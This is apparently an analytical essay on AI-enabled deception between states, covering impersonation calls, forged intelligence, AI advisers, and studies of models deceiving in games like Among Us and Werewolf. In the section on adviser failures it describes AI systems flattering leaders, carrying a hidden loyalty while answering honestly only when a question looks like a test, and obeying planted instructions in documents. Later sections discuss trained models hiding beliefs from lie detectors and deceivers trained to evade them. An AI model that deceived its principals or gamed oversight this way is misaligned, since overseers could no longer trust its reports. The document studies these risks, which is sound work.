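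Two Russian pranksters, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, have fooled officials for years. In November 2022, on the night a missile hit a Polish border village, they reached Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, between his calls with other leaders. Posing as France's president, they kept him talking for seven and a half minutes, and he told them he did not want a war with Russia. His office later confirmed the call. Learning in the middle of a crisis how cautious Duda meant to be would have been valuable to Moscow, even if the call did not change his mind.

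For *两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长* (2026), the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) interviewed the two men about a more recent call. They posed as the head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service and talked for 17 minutes, without showing their faces, to three OpenAI executives who handle national security. By their account, they first fooled a senior Ukrainian official in San Francisco, who then offered to arrange the meeting, so the executives' introduction came from a real official who believed the impersonation.

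Staff who could verify a message don't protect a leader unless they do so. US prosecutors have charged three people with using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million, often by targeting companies' accounting departments, according to the Associated Press' *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026). In Mexico, police arrested a former state treasurer accused of using cloned voices in a scheme to extort judges, governors and employees of the presidency (AFP, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices*, 2026).

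These cases can't show how often such attacks work. Pranksters publish their successes and criminals end up in court, but an intelligence service that has fooled a minister will keep quiet about it.

### What an AI adviser could do

Suppose a defense minister receives a late-night voice message from her counterpart in an allied country. He says a hostile neighbor's missile units are about to fire, and he attaches an intercepted order. He asks her to close her country's airspace within the hour and tell nobody outside her office.

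An AI adviser with access to the ministry's systems could verify the caller's identity by checking whether the message came through a channel the two ministries had agreed on, and by having a duty officer call the counterpart back on a known number. Meanwhile, it could compare the order with satellite images, fuel deliveries and earlier orders from the same units.

It could also list other explanations. The order might belong to an exercise, a third country might have forged it, or it might be genuine but already canceled. For each, the adviser could name the evidence that would confirm it or rule it out, and tell the minister which evidence the staff could get fastest. It could then write the best case against closing the airspace, and point out that a short deadline, a demand for secrecy and a request to bypass normal staff are common signs of fraud.

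A good staff already does all this when it has time, but an AI adviser works faster and does not skip steps, as staff may when they are tired or afraid of annoying the minister. Researchers can't easily run controlled experiments on ministers in a crisis, so most of the evidence that such help works comes from volunteers doing simpler tasks.

### How forgery weakens true reports

Even a leader who never believes a forgery loses something when forgeries become common, because genuine reports become less convincing. Suppose a president thinks there is a 20% chance that a neighbor is preparing an attack. Her intelligence service then obtains an order sending missile units to their launch sites. If an attack is coming, the service has a 56% chance of obtaining such an order. If not, the chance is 6%, since exercises sometimes produce similar orders. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising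 a belief in light of evidence, gives

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if an attack is coming ÷ chance of the report if not)

The odds of an attack before the report are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The order is about 9.3 times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not, so the odds rise to about 2.3, a probability of 70%.

Now suppose a third country wants the two neighbors to fight, and it plants a convincing forgery 40% of the time when the service would otherwise have found nothing. The service then obtains an order 73.6% of the time if an attack is coming and 43.6% of the time if not. Obtaining an order is now only 1.7 times as likely if an attack is coming as if not, so it raises the president's estimate of the chance of an attack from 20% to 30%.

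| Chance of a forgery when there is no other report | Belief in an attack after seeing an order |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 80% | 22% |

If the president mobilizes only when she thinks an attack is more likely than not, a 10% chance of forgery is enough to stop her from acting on a genuine order. A country that is preparing an attack could therefore benefit from sending her many false warnings first.

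An adviser with a good test can restore much of the lost value. Suppose it can compare the order with classified records, and that 95% of genuine orders and 10% of forgeries pass. If the chance of forgery is 40%, an order that passes raises the president's belief to 59%, and one that fails lowers it to 12%.

The adviser also has to trace where reports come from. Without forgery, two independent orders of the original quality would raise the president's belief from 20% to about 96%. But if one forger wrote both, the second order should not raise the president's belief any further.

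### Why more data may not help

Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, expects AI to help deceivers more than the people trying to see through them. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) describes "fog of war machines", automated planners that would combine decoys, fake radio traffic and carefully placed real equipment to confuse an enemy's sensors. A state hiding its forces knows where they are and how they look to a sensor, so it can build an accurate model of them and test its tricks in advance. The state looking for them has to learn from incomplete data, some of which the other side has faked.

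Geist and Blumenthal's argument also gives reason to doubt that forgeries can be detected by comparing them with genuine records. A detector needs genuine examples for comparison, and a state can deny an opponent clean ones by adding fake-looking features to its real signals, so that real and false traffic look equally suspicious.

Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book on AI and nuclear war. Herbert Lin reviewed the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), and argued that extra data may not produce extra knowledge, partly because some of it will be unreliable. An analyst needs a theory about which data to discount. That theory can't come from the data alone, because any data used to support it might also be false. If the theory is wrong, adding data can make the conclusion worse.

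The other reason is the amount of computation required. Suppose satellites spot 30 objects, each of which could be a real missile launcher or a decoy. There are about a billion possible combinations, and ten more objects would multiply that number by 1,024. If clues about one object affect how an analyst should interpret the others, the computer can't always judge each object separately, and the work can grow faster than any plausible increase in computing power.

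Herbert Lin qualifies this second reason by noting that the mathematical result concerns the hardest possible cases, which a commander may never face. A minister checking one suspicious letter faces a far smaller problem than a navy searching an ocean for submarines. Computers can also find approximate answers much faster than perfect ones, although the approximate answers may be badly wrong if the designers' assumptions about the problem are wrong.

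Deceivers can also aim to confuse without promoting any single lie. A review of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* in the journal Insight Turkey describes what he calls engineered multistability, in which a state arranges evidence to support several conflicting explanations that nobody can quickly rule out. An honest adviser would have to tell the leader that it did not know which was true. That answer would be correct and would prevent false confidence, but the attacker would still have caused a delay.

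Geist's case is theoretical and concerns military sensors more than letters or phone calls, but its general point applies to both. An adviser gains more from a source the attacker can't reach than from having more sources the attacker can reach.

### Whether uncertainty steadies nuclear deterrence

Geist thinks this fog could make nuclear war less likely. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could strike back after being attacked. Some analysts fear that AI will find the submarines and mobile launchers that countries would use to strike back, which would make a surprise attack more tempting. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarizes Geist's reply that AI deception may keep these weapons hidden and so preserve deterrence.

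Even a little doubt matters a lot here, because the attacker has to find nearly every launcher, and a single one it misses could destroy a city. Suppose a country has 40 mobile launchers and its enemy has an independent 99% chance of locating each one. The enemy then has a 67% chance of locating them all. If decoys lower the chance for each launcher to 95%, the chance of locating them all falls to 13%.

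History gives this view some support. Herbert Lin points out that when radar exposed bombers, air forces responded by jamming it, flying low and dropping chaff, material that clutters radar screens. He finds it absurd to think a nuclear state would do nothing while its missiles became easier to find.

But fog has a different effect on a leader trying to tell whether an attack has begun. In their 2019 article, Geist and Blumenthal themselves predicted "a more jittery world" where states feel insecure because they know their enemies may be hiding something, and even sincere attempts to build trust would look suspicious. Lonergan notes that deterrence is more likely to fail when states misread each other, so AI that gives them a more accurate picture could strengthen deterrence.

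Uncertainty may therefore discourage a planned first strike when a government doesn't know where its enemy's missiles are, but encourage a mistaken one when it can't tell whether they have already been launched. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that an AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones, and that enemies might hack it or feed it false signals. A government that trusted such a system completely might also leave no one on duty to question a false alarm, as Petrov did.

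Horowitz argues that states confident in their ability to strike back have less reason to take such risks with AI. On this view, if a country's own missiles are well hidden, its leaders have time to wait and check when they are unsure about other countries' missiles.

### How the adviser itself can fail

Attackers could deceive a leader indirectly by corrupting what the AI adviser reads. They could plant false articles for it to find, as Russia's Pravda network may be doing with public chatbots, or hide instructions in a document telling an AI to rate it as reliable. False evidence can also reach the adviser without any attacker. When a British police force decided to keep Israeli fans away from a football match, its case cited an earlier match that an AI tool had invented. A leader's adviser that later read the police report would have found the false claim in an official document.

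A hidden loyalty would be harder to find. Someone who tampered with an adviser's training might make it honest about everything except one country or one arms deal. If it answered 10,000 questions a year and lied once, investigators who checked 500 answers at random would have a 5% chance of including the lie. They would do better to test it on the subjects a foreign power cares about most, but an adviser with a well-designed loyalty might answer honestly whenever a question looked like a test.

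An AI adviser can mislead a leader through flattery even if no enemy has interfered with it. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. If a president already suspects a neighboring state, her adviser could keep finding more reasons for suspicion, and a forgery that confirmed the suspicion would then be especially effective. Staff can test for this by submitting the same evidence twice, once with a note that the president believes it and once with a note that she doubts it. If the assessment changes, the adviser is responding to the president's views.

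A leader can also trust an honest AI adviser too much, which researchers call automation bias, or reject its good advice, which they call algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was randomly right or wrong.

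People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months may therefore be more at risk than one who has never tried it. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. People also relied more on the advice when the images were harder.

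In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to people closer to real decision-makers, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier experiment. When the AI was wrong on the easier images, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they heard that the AI had been tested extensively and 4.6% when they heard that testing was still under way, while the comparison group responded about the same in both cases.

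This suggests that training can reduce automation bias, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The comparison group took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took part in 2025. The cadets had also scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the comparison group, although the estimates adjust for that. The result may not apply to ministers, because the cadets were in their early twenties and the AI gave only a verdict, with no arguments for it. An adviser that can argue for its verdict would probably be harder to resist, given how strongly AI persuades people in conversation.

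The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. By the study's count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the number of trials suggests that it includes many in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Still, rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected its combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Petrov, by contrast, was right to doubt his machine, so no general rule about trusting machines would have worked in both cases.

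### The danger of a useful adviser

An adviser that is right nearly all the time could become dangerous because of its record. Suppose a prime minister ignores its warning about a bank and the bank collapses, then follows its advice on a strike and the strike ends. After a few hundred such experiences, she will reasonably trust its advice over her own first impression. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, a good record made it much easier for an AI to talk people out of correct answers.

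An AI adviser would also shape what a leader sees. If it summarizes her reading, it can leave out an inconvenient report or present a weak version of the opposing case. Other sources may seem to offer independent confirmation of what it tells her, but her staff's memo, a think tank's study and hundreds of letters from citizens might all rely on the same AI model. She can't easily rely on the adviser less, because a government that double-checks everything will move more slowly than rivals that don't.

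An AI adviser in this position could deceive a leader without being extraordinarily persuasive. It could falsely tell her that an ally's ambassador was secretly working for a rival, and the claim would be in the same format as its many true reports.

Skeptics reply that governments already manage biased advisers. Generals exaggerate threats that justify their budgets, economists have political leanings, and experts tend to think their own subject deserves more attention. Leaders sometimes trust them too much or too little. The results are often bad but rarely destroy a democracy, because leaders hear from rival experts and do much of the thinking themselves. Developers and governments would also have some control over what an AI adviser does, especially on the most important questions.

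The two sides differ mainly over whether leaders will still understand the advice. As long as a minister can follow the reasoning and ask a human expert about it, an AI adviser resembles a very well-informed official with unknown biases. If decisions become so fast or so technical that she can only accept or reject a conclusion, old methods of managing advisers will stop working. A biased AI model could also affect more decisions than a biased general, who affects one ministry, because the same model could advise every ministry and allied governments at once.

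### Possible safeguards

A government could consult several advisers and investigate a report if any of them objects. Suppose each adviser misses 10% of forgeries. If their mistakes are independent, three advisers will all miss one forgery in a thousand. But if half of each adviser's misses come from a flaw they all share, all three will miss about one forgery in twenty, and adding ten more advisers with the same flaw would barely help. Extra advisers also raise more false alarms. If each independently objects to 5% of genuine reports, at least one of the three will object to about 14% of them.

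Three AI products may not give independent advice, because they may share an underlying model, have learned from the same websites, or use the same intelligence feed. A better arrangement would use models from different developers and give them different evidence. One might receive only satellite and radar data, and another only reports from human agents. At least one adviser should be a person who hasn't read the AI systems' conclusions. To get this variety, a government may have to accept a less capable model as one of its advisers.

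A leader could also have one AI adviser argue that a report is genuine and another argue that it is forged, and let each request new evidence. In the experiments described earlier, people judged claims more accurately after hearing two AIs debate, though the gains were moderate and a manipulative style could sway the verdict. People should do the judging, since a weak AI judge did worse after a debate than before it. If both advisers have read the same forged file and neither suspects it, they may argue only about how to respond.

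Verified channels have the most direct support from real cases. If ministers discussed official business only through accounts that both governments had registered, and called back on a known number before answering anything unusual, the people impersonating Rubio and Wiles would probably have failed. The method requires few resources and doesn't depend on anyone recognizing a fake voice. It is weaker when a trusted intermediary vouches for the impostor, as happened in the OpenAI call, so staff have to verify the person as well as the introduction. A callback also fails if the attacker controls the real phone, and it can't reveal that an honest colleague has believed a lie.

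A compulsory delay before irreversible acts gives the other safeguards time to work. It would help most against attacks that rely on urgency, as the airspace request did. Burnham became suspicious after only a few messages. While staff check a warning, a government can take reversible steps, such as moving aircraft away from their bases or calling in extra crews. These steps can still alarm a neighbor, and that might be enough for an attacker.

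Leaders have the least time to delay in a nuclear crisis, since a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Horowitz suggests that AI might give them more time to think by recognizing a launch sooner. Attackers could also exploit a rule of delay by raising false doubts about a true warning. Waiting helps only if new, independent evidence arrives. If every source the staff consult has copied the same forgery, an extra hour of checking will make the leader more certain that the forgery is real.

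## Whether the side with the stronger model wins

Callbacks, delays and independent evidence help any government that uses them, regardless of which AI it has. If two rivals are equally careful, the one with the more capable AI might still win, whether it is the deceiver or the target. In experimental games, better models tend to beat worse ones, but changing the rules can matter as much as using a better model. When the targets are people, a small lead in general ability adds little persuasive power, and the state with the weaker model can make up much of the difference cheaply. A lead probably matters most when one state's AI tries to fool another state's AI adviser.

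### The claim as a formula

The Elo system, which comes from chess, rates players so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often each will win. If a deceiver has a rating of D and the target trying to spot the deception has a rating of T, then

chance that the deceiver wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((T − D) / 400))

When both sides have equal ratings, the deceiver wins half the time. The deceiver wins about 64% of contests with a 100-point lead, 76% with a 200-point lead, and 91% with a 400-point lead. A deceiver 400 points behind still wins 9% of the time, so a better model can't make a target safe from an attacker who can keep trying.

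D and T measure skill at deceiving and detecting, but people who say the stronger model wins usually mean the model with more general ability. Whether they are right depends on two slopes, the points of deceiving skill and the points of detecting skill that a model gains with each point of general ability. The table shows how often the deceiver wins after both sides' models improve, starting from a time when deceivers and detectors were evenly matched.

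| Skill gained per point of ability (deceiving / detecting) | Both models gain 400 points | Deceiver's gains 600, detector's 400 | Deceiver's gains 400, detector's 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 50% | 76% | 24% |
| 1 / 0.5 | 76% | 91% | 64% |
| 0.5 / 1 | 24% | 36% | 9% |

The side with the stronger model wins most contests, whether it is deceiving or detecting, only if ability improves both skills about equally. If ability improves deception twice as much as detection, the deceiver wins most contests even with the weaker model, and general progress in AI favors offense. Progress favors defense if detection improves twice as much instead. If ability added almost nothing to either skill, win rates would stay close to 50% whichever side had the better model.

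### Deceiving and detecting in Among Us

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) estimated both skills by having AI models play a text version of the video game of that name. Five crewmates try to finish a list of tasks while two impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body, the players talk and vote on whom to throw out. The models received the rules but no advice on how to lie.

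The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, and gave each model one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had much higher ratings as impostors than other models. As crewmates, they were only about as good as smaller and simpler models. In another 400 games between two models, the larger one did better as an impostor and the smaller one did better as a crewmate. These results suggest that greater ability helps models more with deceiving others than with detecting deception.

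The game may exaggerate the difference. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without catching anyone, so their rating only partly measures detection. Each crewmate also has four teammates, while each impostor has only one. A single crewmate's skill therefore affects the result less, which could give good and bad detectors similar ratings. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in the party game Mafia, where general ability raised skill at detecting more than skill at deceiving.

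### What newer games add

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) accounted for team size by estimating how much each model contributed in each role. They analyzed 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. Among the others, the Seer secretly learns someone's role each night, and the Doctor can protect someone from the werewolves.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash helped their teams in every role, whether they were lying or trying to identify liars, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini hurt its teams in every role. We would expect this if more capable models are better at both deceiving and detecting deception. But the strongest model varied by game. Gemini 3 Pro also came first at chess, yet it lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most. A state that buys the model with the best general scores may therefore not get the best deceiver.

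The rules also strongly affected which side won. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles against itself, the villagers' side won 73% of games under the standard rules and 57% under revised ones, a drop of about 130 Elo points. Most of the drop came when the researchers stopped tied votes from eliminating anyone and fixed the order in which players spoke and voted. *WOLF*, by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), used the same mix of roles in a different set-up, and the werewolves won 70 games out of 100. A win rate from one such game is therefore weak evidence of which side would win a contest between states, where the rules include how quickly a minister must act and whom she can call.

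Deception is easier to detect with more time. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026), an AI read transcripts of Mafia games and tried to identify the two secret killers. In games played by AIs, it named at least one killer 31% of the time after one in-game day and 69% after three. Overall, it did slightly worse on AI players than on human ones (52% against 59%), but the study used old models and covered only 35 AI games and 28 human ones, so the gap could be due to chance.

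A better model may not help an honest side if nobody believes it. For *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents choose among four rooms, one of them deadly, and told only one agent which room that was. The informed agent deceived the others in 73% of games, counting silence as deception, and the more capable models from each developer were no more honest than the less capable ones. These results measure willingness to deceive, not skill at it. But even when the informed agent was honest, at least one other agent entered the deadly room in 88% of games, often after doubting the warning. When all four agents knew that one of them had the information, this happened in only one of 229 honest games, a far bigger difference than any change of model made.

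The evidence that a stronger model wins is clearest when the target is a weak AI. In debates described in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval* (2026), a stronger model persuaded a weaker one every time. When the roles were reversed, the weaker model persuaded the stronger one in 70.5% of debates, and in 78.5% when it could look up persuasion strategies, so good tools partly made up for lower ability. The target also matters. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 swayed two smaller models but failed to sway Claude Sonnet 4.6. A government that relies on a cheap AI adviser may therefore be vulnerable to persuasion even by rivals whose own models are unexceptional.

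### Looking inside the model

A defender who can see a model's internal activity has a large advantage over one who sees only its words. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, on examples of a model told to be honest or dishonest. The probes detected deception in the game Among Us with an AUROC of 95% to 99%, although their training data included no examples from the game.

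Later work found that these results depend on how the model came to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. When instructions told a model to lie, detectors did better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Three detectors that used a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers had been right 81% to 85% of the time on instructed lies. On the trained models, their accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is no better than guessing. A fourth method, having another AI read the model's private reasoning, was right 82% of the time, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

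All four methods need access that a target state rarely has. A rival runs its model on its own computers and sends out only the finished message. If the rival uses an open-weight model, the target can download the same one, but without the rival's secret instructions or any extra training the rival has done. The operators could also give the model a forged document that it treats as genuine, so that it passes on false claims with no internal sign of deception. Probes are more useful to a government that wants to inspect its own AI adviser.

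### How much persuasion a lead buys

The best evidence on human targets comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The largest model was trained with more than 10,000 times as much computing power as the smallest.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion on a 100-point scale. The leading models at the time shifted people's views by 10.6 points, so a tenfold increase would make them about 15% more persuasive. Among the leading companies' own models, they found no reliable link between size and persuasion.

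Post-training, the further training that companies give a finished model, mattered more than compute. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while giving it personal information about the listener added only 0.4.

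| Change to the AI | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 times the training compute | 3.2 (predicted) |
| 10 times the training compute | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

A small lead in model size therefore adds little persuasive effect. Doubling the training compute would add about half a point. A state whose model had a tenth of the compute would move each person by about 9.0 points instead of 10.6, so it could match the total effect of a million conversations by holding about 180,000 more, provided there were more people to reach. The later experiments against human experts would have cost roughly $3.70 per conversation, including payment for people's time. At that rate, the extra conversations would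 cost about $670,000, far less than training a model ten times larger.

Later models have followed the same pattern. The most persuasive model in the 2025 experiments moved people by 11.8 points, and the AI systems that beat champion debaters in 2026 averaged about 13, although models had become much better at other tasks. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different issues. The AI systems lost their lead over the debaters when the researchers slowed them to human speed, and even small models can write fast.

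Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive choices of model, training and instructions would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate, so a state that tunes a model this way for use abroad would be unwise to use it to advise its own ministers.

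### What the gap means for weaker states

In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The gap varies by task, and the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so a government with access to those would be further ahead.

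A three-month lead is probably worth little for mass persuasion. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the lead would amount to about 1.5 times the compute, which would add 0.3 points to the persuasive effect. A lead in post-training could be worth more, since the two versions of GPT-4o came out less than eight months apart. But a weaker state can do some post-training of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second AI system that predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would change a person's mind the most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

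The selection method needed 56,283 recorded conversations. If each took nine minutes and participants earned £12 an hour, their time would have cost about £100,000, which almost any government could afford. The method added only 0.6 points to the leading companies' models, so it helped developers who were behind more than those in front.

Weaker states have a harder time detecting deception aimed at their leaders because they have fewer satellites and secret records to check a forgery against, and no model can make up for missing evidence. Their options for an AI adviser also have drawbacks. An open-weight model is slightly weaker, and an attacker can practice deceiving a private copy of it. A closed model from abroad is harder to practice on, but a foreign company controls it and may be able to read ministers' questions. Sharing evidence and human analysts with allies would probably protect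 a small country better than switching to a model three months newer.

### Why states may race anyway

Suppose two governments are deciding whether to build AI for persuading each other's citizens. If only one does, it gains influence. If both do, the effects roughly cancel and both have wasted money. Both would be better off if neither built it than if both did, but each does better by building it whatever the other decides. Neither can easily check on the other, because this research needs no test range or missile silo that a satellite could photograph.

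Defensive research makes the problem worse because it closely resembles offensive research and can serve the same purpose. A system that predicts how much a message will change people's minds could warn them about manipulative messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues used one to choose the most persuasive reply. Cooney and colleagues released their lying models and their detectors so that others could improve on them. An attacker could use the detectors to train a model whose lies evade them.

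Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that others could use their game to train better deceivers. They compare this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a germ more dangerous to study it. They consider the risk relatively low because such models would be no better at economically valuable work and would stay inside the game. These reasons are weaker for governments, because an intelligence service does not need its deceiver to do economically valuable work, and the researchers accept that deceptive methods learned in one setting can carry over to others.

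Fear of falling behind may lead states to spend more on persuasive AI than the evidence justifies. If a government knew that ten times the compute would add less than two points of persuasion, it might spend the money on something else. But it can't see its rival's results, and officials who have to plan for the worst may assume the rival has found something much better. Publishing experiments on persuasion can reduce this fear, though it also shows attackers which methods work.

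### Power for the companies that supply both sides

If rival campaigns or governments all rent the same few models, the companies that make those models may gain more than any of their customers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that this could happen even if everyone had equal access, because a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. A company favors one side of a border dispute, for example, if its model will defend that side's position but not the other's.

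A supplier that refuses nothing could still tilt a contest by giving one customer a version of its model that is a point or two less persuasive. Post-training alone can change a model's persuasive effect by several points. The customer would probably need a controlled experiment with thousands of people to notice the difference. The supplier's home government might order it to weaken a customer's model in this way, and the supplier's power would then belong to that state.

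Open-weight models limit this power. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can switch to a free model, so the supplier's power depends on how much better its own model is. For mass persuasion, that lead seems small. Suppliers have more power over customers whose AI advisers need the best available reasoning, and over a ministry that has connected its adviser to all of its files, since switching would take months of work. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could also spread power, for example by helping small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

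### When a race levels off and when it runs away

The long-run effect of a small lead in this race depends on whether leads tend to shrink or grow. Suppose one state's system is 50 Elo points ahead, enough to win 57% of contests. If the lead shrinks by 20% a year, it will be about 20 points after four years. If it grows by 30% a year, it will be 143 points after four years and 408 after eight, enough to win 91% of contests.

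Leads in persuasion shrink because rivals copy successful methods, developers release open-weight models, and each further gain of 1.6 points takes ten times as much compute as the last. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that human psychology may set hard limits on how far people can be persuaded.

A lead would grow if being ahead made it easier to get further ahead. The owner of the most popular chatbot can learn from more conversations than its rivals can, and a state with the best AI could use it to speed up research on the next one. Either advantage could keep the lead from leveling off, particularly if the leader discovered techniques that others could not copy by studying its messages.

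Deception can also outpace detection while the two states stay level. If ability helps deceiving twice as much as detecting, and both states' models gain 100 points of ability a year, the deceiver's advantage grows by 50 points a year. After eight years, each state would fool the other in 91% of attempts. The game studies disagree about which skill improves faster, and none of them tested forged intelligence reports on an AI adviser with access to secret records. A government could test this by having each new generation of models try to deceive its own adviser and tracking whether the success rate rises.

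## Whether states will use the defenses they have

Most governments could afford to test their AI advisers in this way, verify callers by calling them back, warn the public, and press platforms to remove fake accounts. But before the November 2026 midterm elections, the United States cut back the federal offices that tracked foreign influence, while European governments were building up their own. AI companies track some foreign influence because they can see propagandists using their models, but they can't see operators who run open-weight models on their own computers.

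### The American retreat

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up a war room for each federal election from 2018 to 2024. In 2024 its staff exchanged intelligence with state and local officials, updated reporters every few hours and taught the public about foreign disinformation. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency would be largely absent on election day in 2026.

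The administration had already cut several other defenses:

- **FBI:** In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated covert foreign campaigns and warned companies about them.
- **CISA:** In early 2025, the agency suspended staff who worked on election disinformation and stopped funding a center through which election offices shared warnings about threats.
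- **State Department:** In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that countered foreign disinformation abroad.
- **Intelligence agencies:** In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its main functions elsewhere.

In Raw Story's *'Keeps me up at night'* (2026), state election officials say they have lost federal cybersecurity support they had relied on. DiMolfetta reports that cooperation with companies has weakened too. Intelligence agencies were still monitoring Russian and other schemes in October, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *With Threats to Midterms, States Say Trump Isn’t Helping* (2026). The government was therefore still gathering warnings but had fewer ways to pass them to people who could act on them.

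Private groups can fill part of the gap, as fact-checkers and a research firm did with the fake Talarico video, but they rarely have access to the intelligence needed to warn people in advance.

The administration's main reason for the cuts is free speech. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed an order accusing the previous government of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting misinformation. Rubio said his department's office had spent millions of dollars silencing Americans. Bondi also wanted to free resources for other priorities, and Gabbard called the intelligence center redundant.

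The objection has some basis. Federal officials had passed Americans' posts to social media companies, which removed some of them. A federal judge ruled in 2023 that the government had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials' conduct was lawful.

But this reason does not justify all the cuts. CISA had stopped forwarding posts by the 2022 election, and helping a county protect its computers does not restrict anyone's speech. The administration could have banned officials from flagging Americans' posts while letting them keep sharing information about foreign accounts. Trump does not dismiss the threat itself. He warned in a televised address in July 2026 that foreign powers could attack American election systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S.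 Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*

Nobody can say how many votes the cuts affected, if any. According to the article, the effect of one foreign campaign can't be isolated because too many other things influence voters, so US investigations have concentrated on how common the campaigns are and how they work.

### What European governments have built

In 2021 France set up Viginum, an agency that looks for foreign digital interference. It studies public posts and can't order a platform to remove anything. French rules define this interference by four features: a foreign state or group is involved, the material is clearly false or misleading, someone spreads it artificially or automatically on a large scale, and it threatens the country's basic interests. The agency's mandate therefore doesn't cover a French citizen's sincere but mistaken post, which partly answers the American objection.

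Viginum exposed the Pravda network in February 2024, after identifying 193 of its websites. In May 2025 it published an analysis of 77 operations by Storm-1516, the Russia-linked group behind the Talarico video. Exposure did not stop either group, although it helped others recognize their methods.

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in January 2022, tracks foreign campaigns and trains local officials and journalists. One of its first tasks was to respond to videos claiming that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. Like Viginum, it deals only with foreign threats.

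The European Commission announced its European Democracy Shield in November 2025. The plan includes a network of independent fact-checkers and a center where member states can pool warnings and expertise. Countries choose whether to join the center, so a government that benefits from foreign propaganda could stay out.

### Moldova's election in 2025

Moldova, a small country between Romania and Ukraine, faced a hard test of its defenses in its parliamentary election on September 28, 2025. A year earlier, a referendum on joining the European Union had passed with just over 50% of the vote, after what police described as a huge Russian-backed vote-buying scheme.

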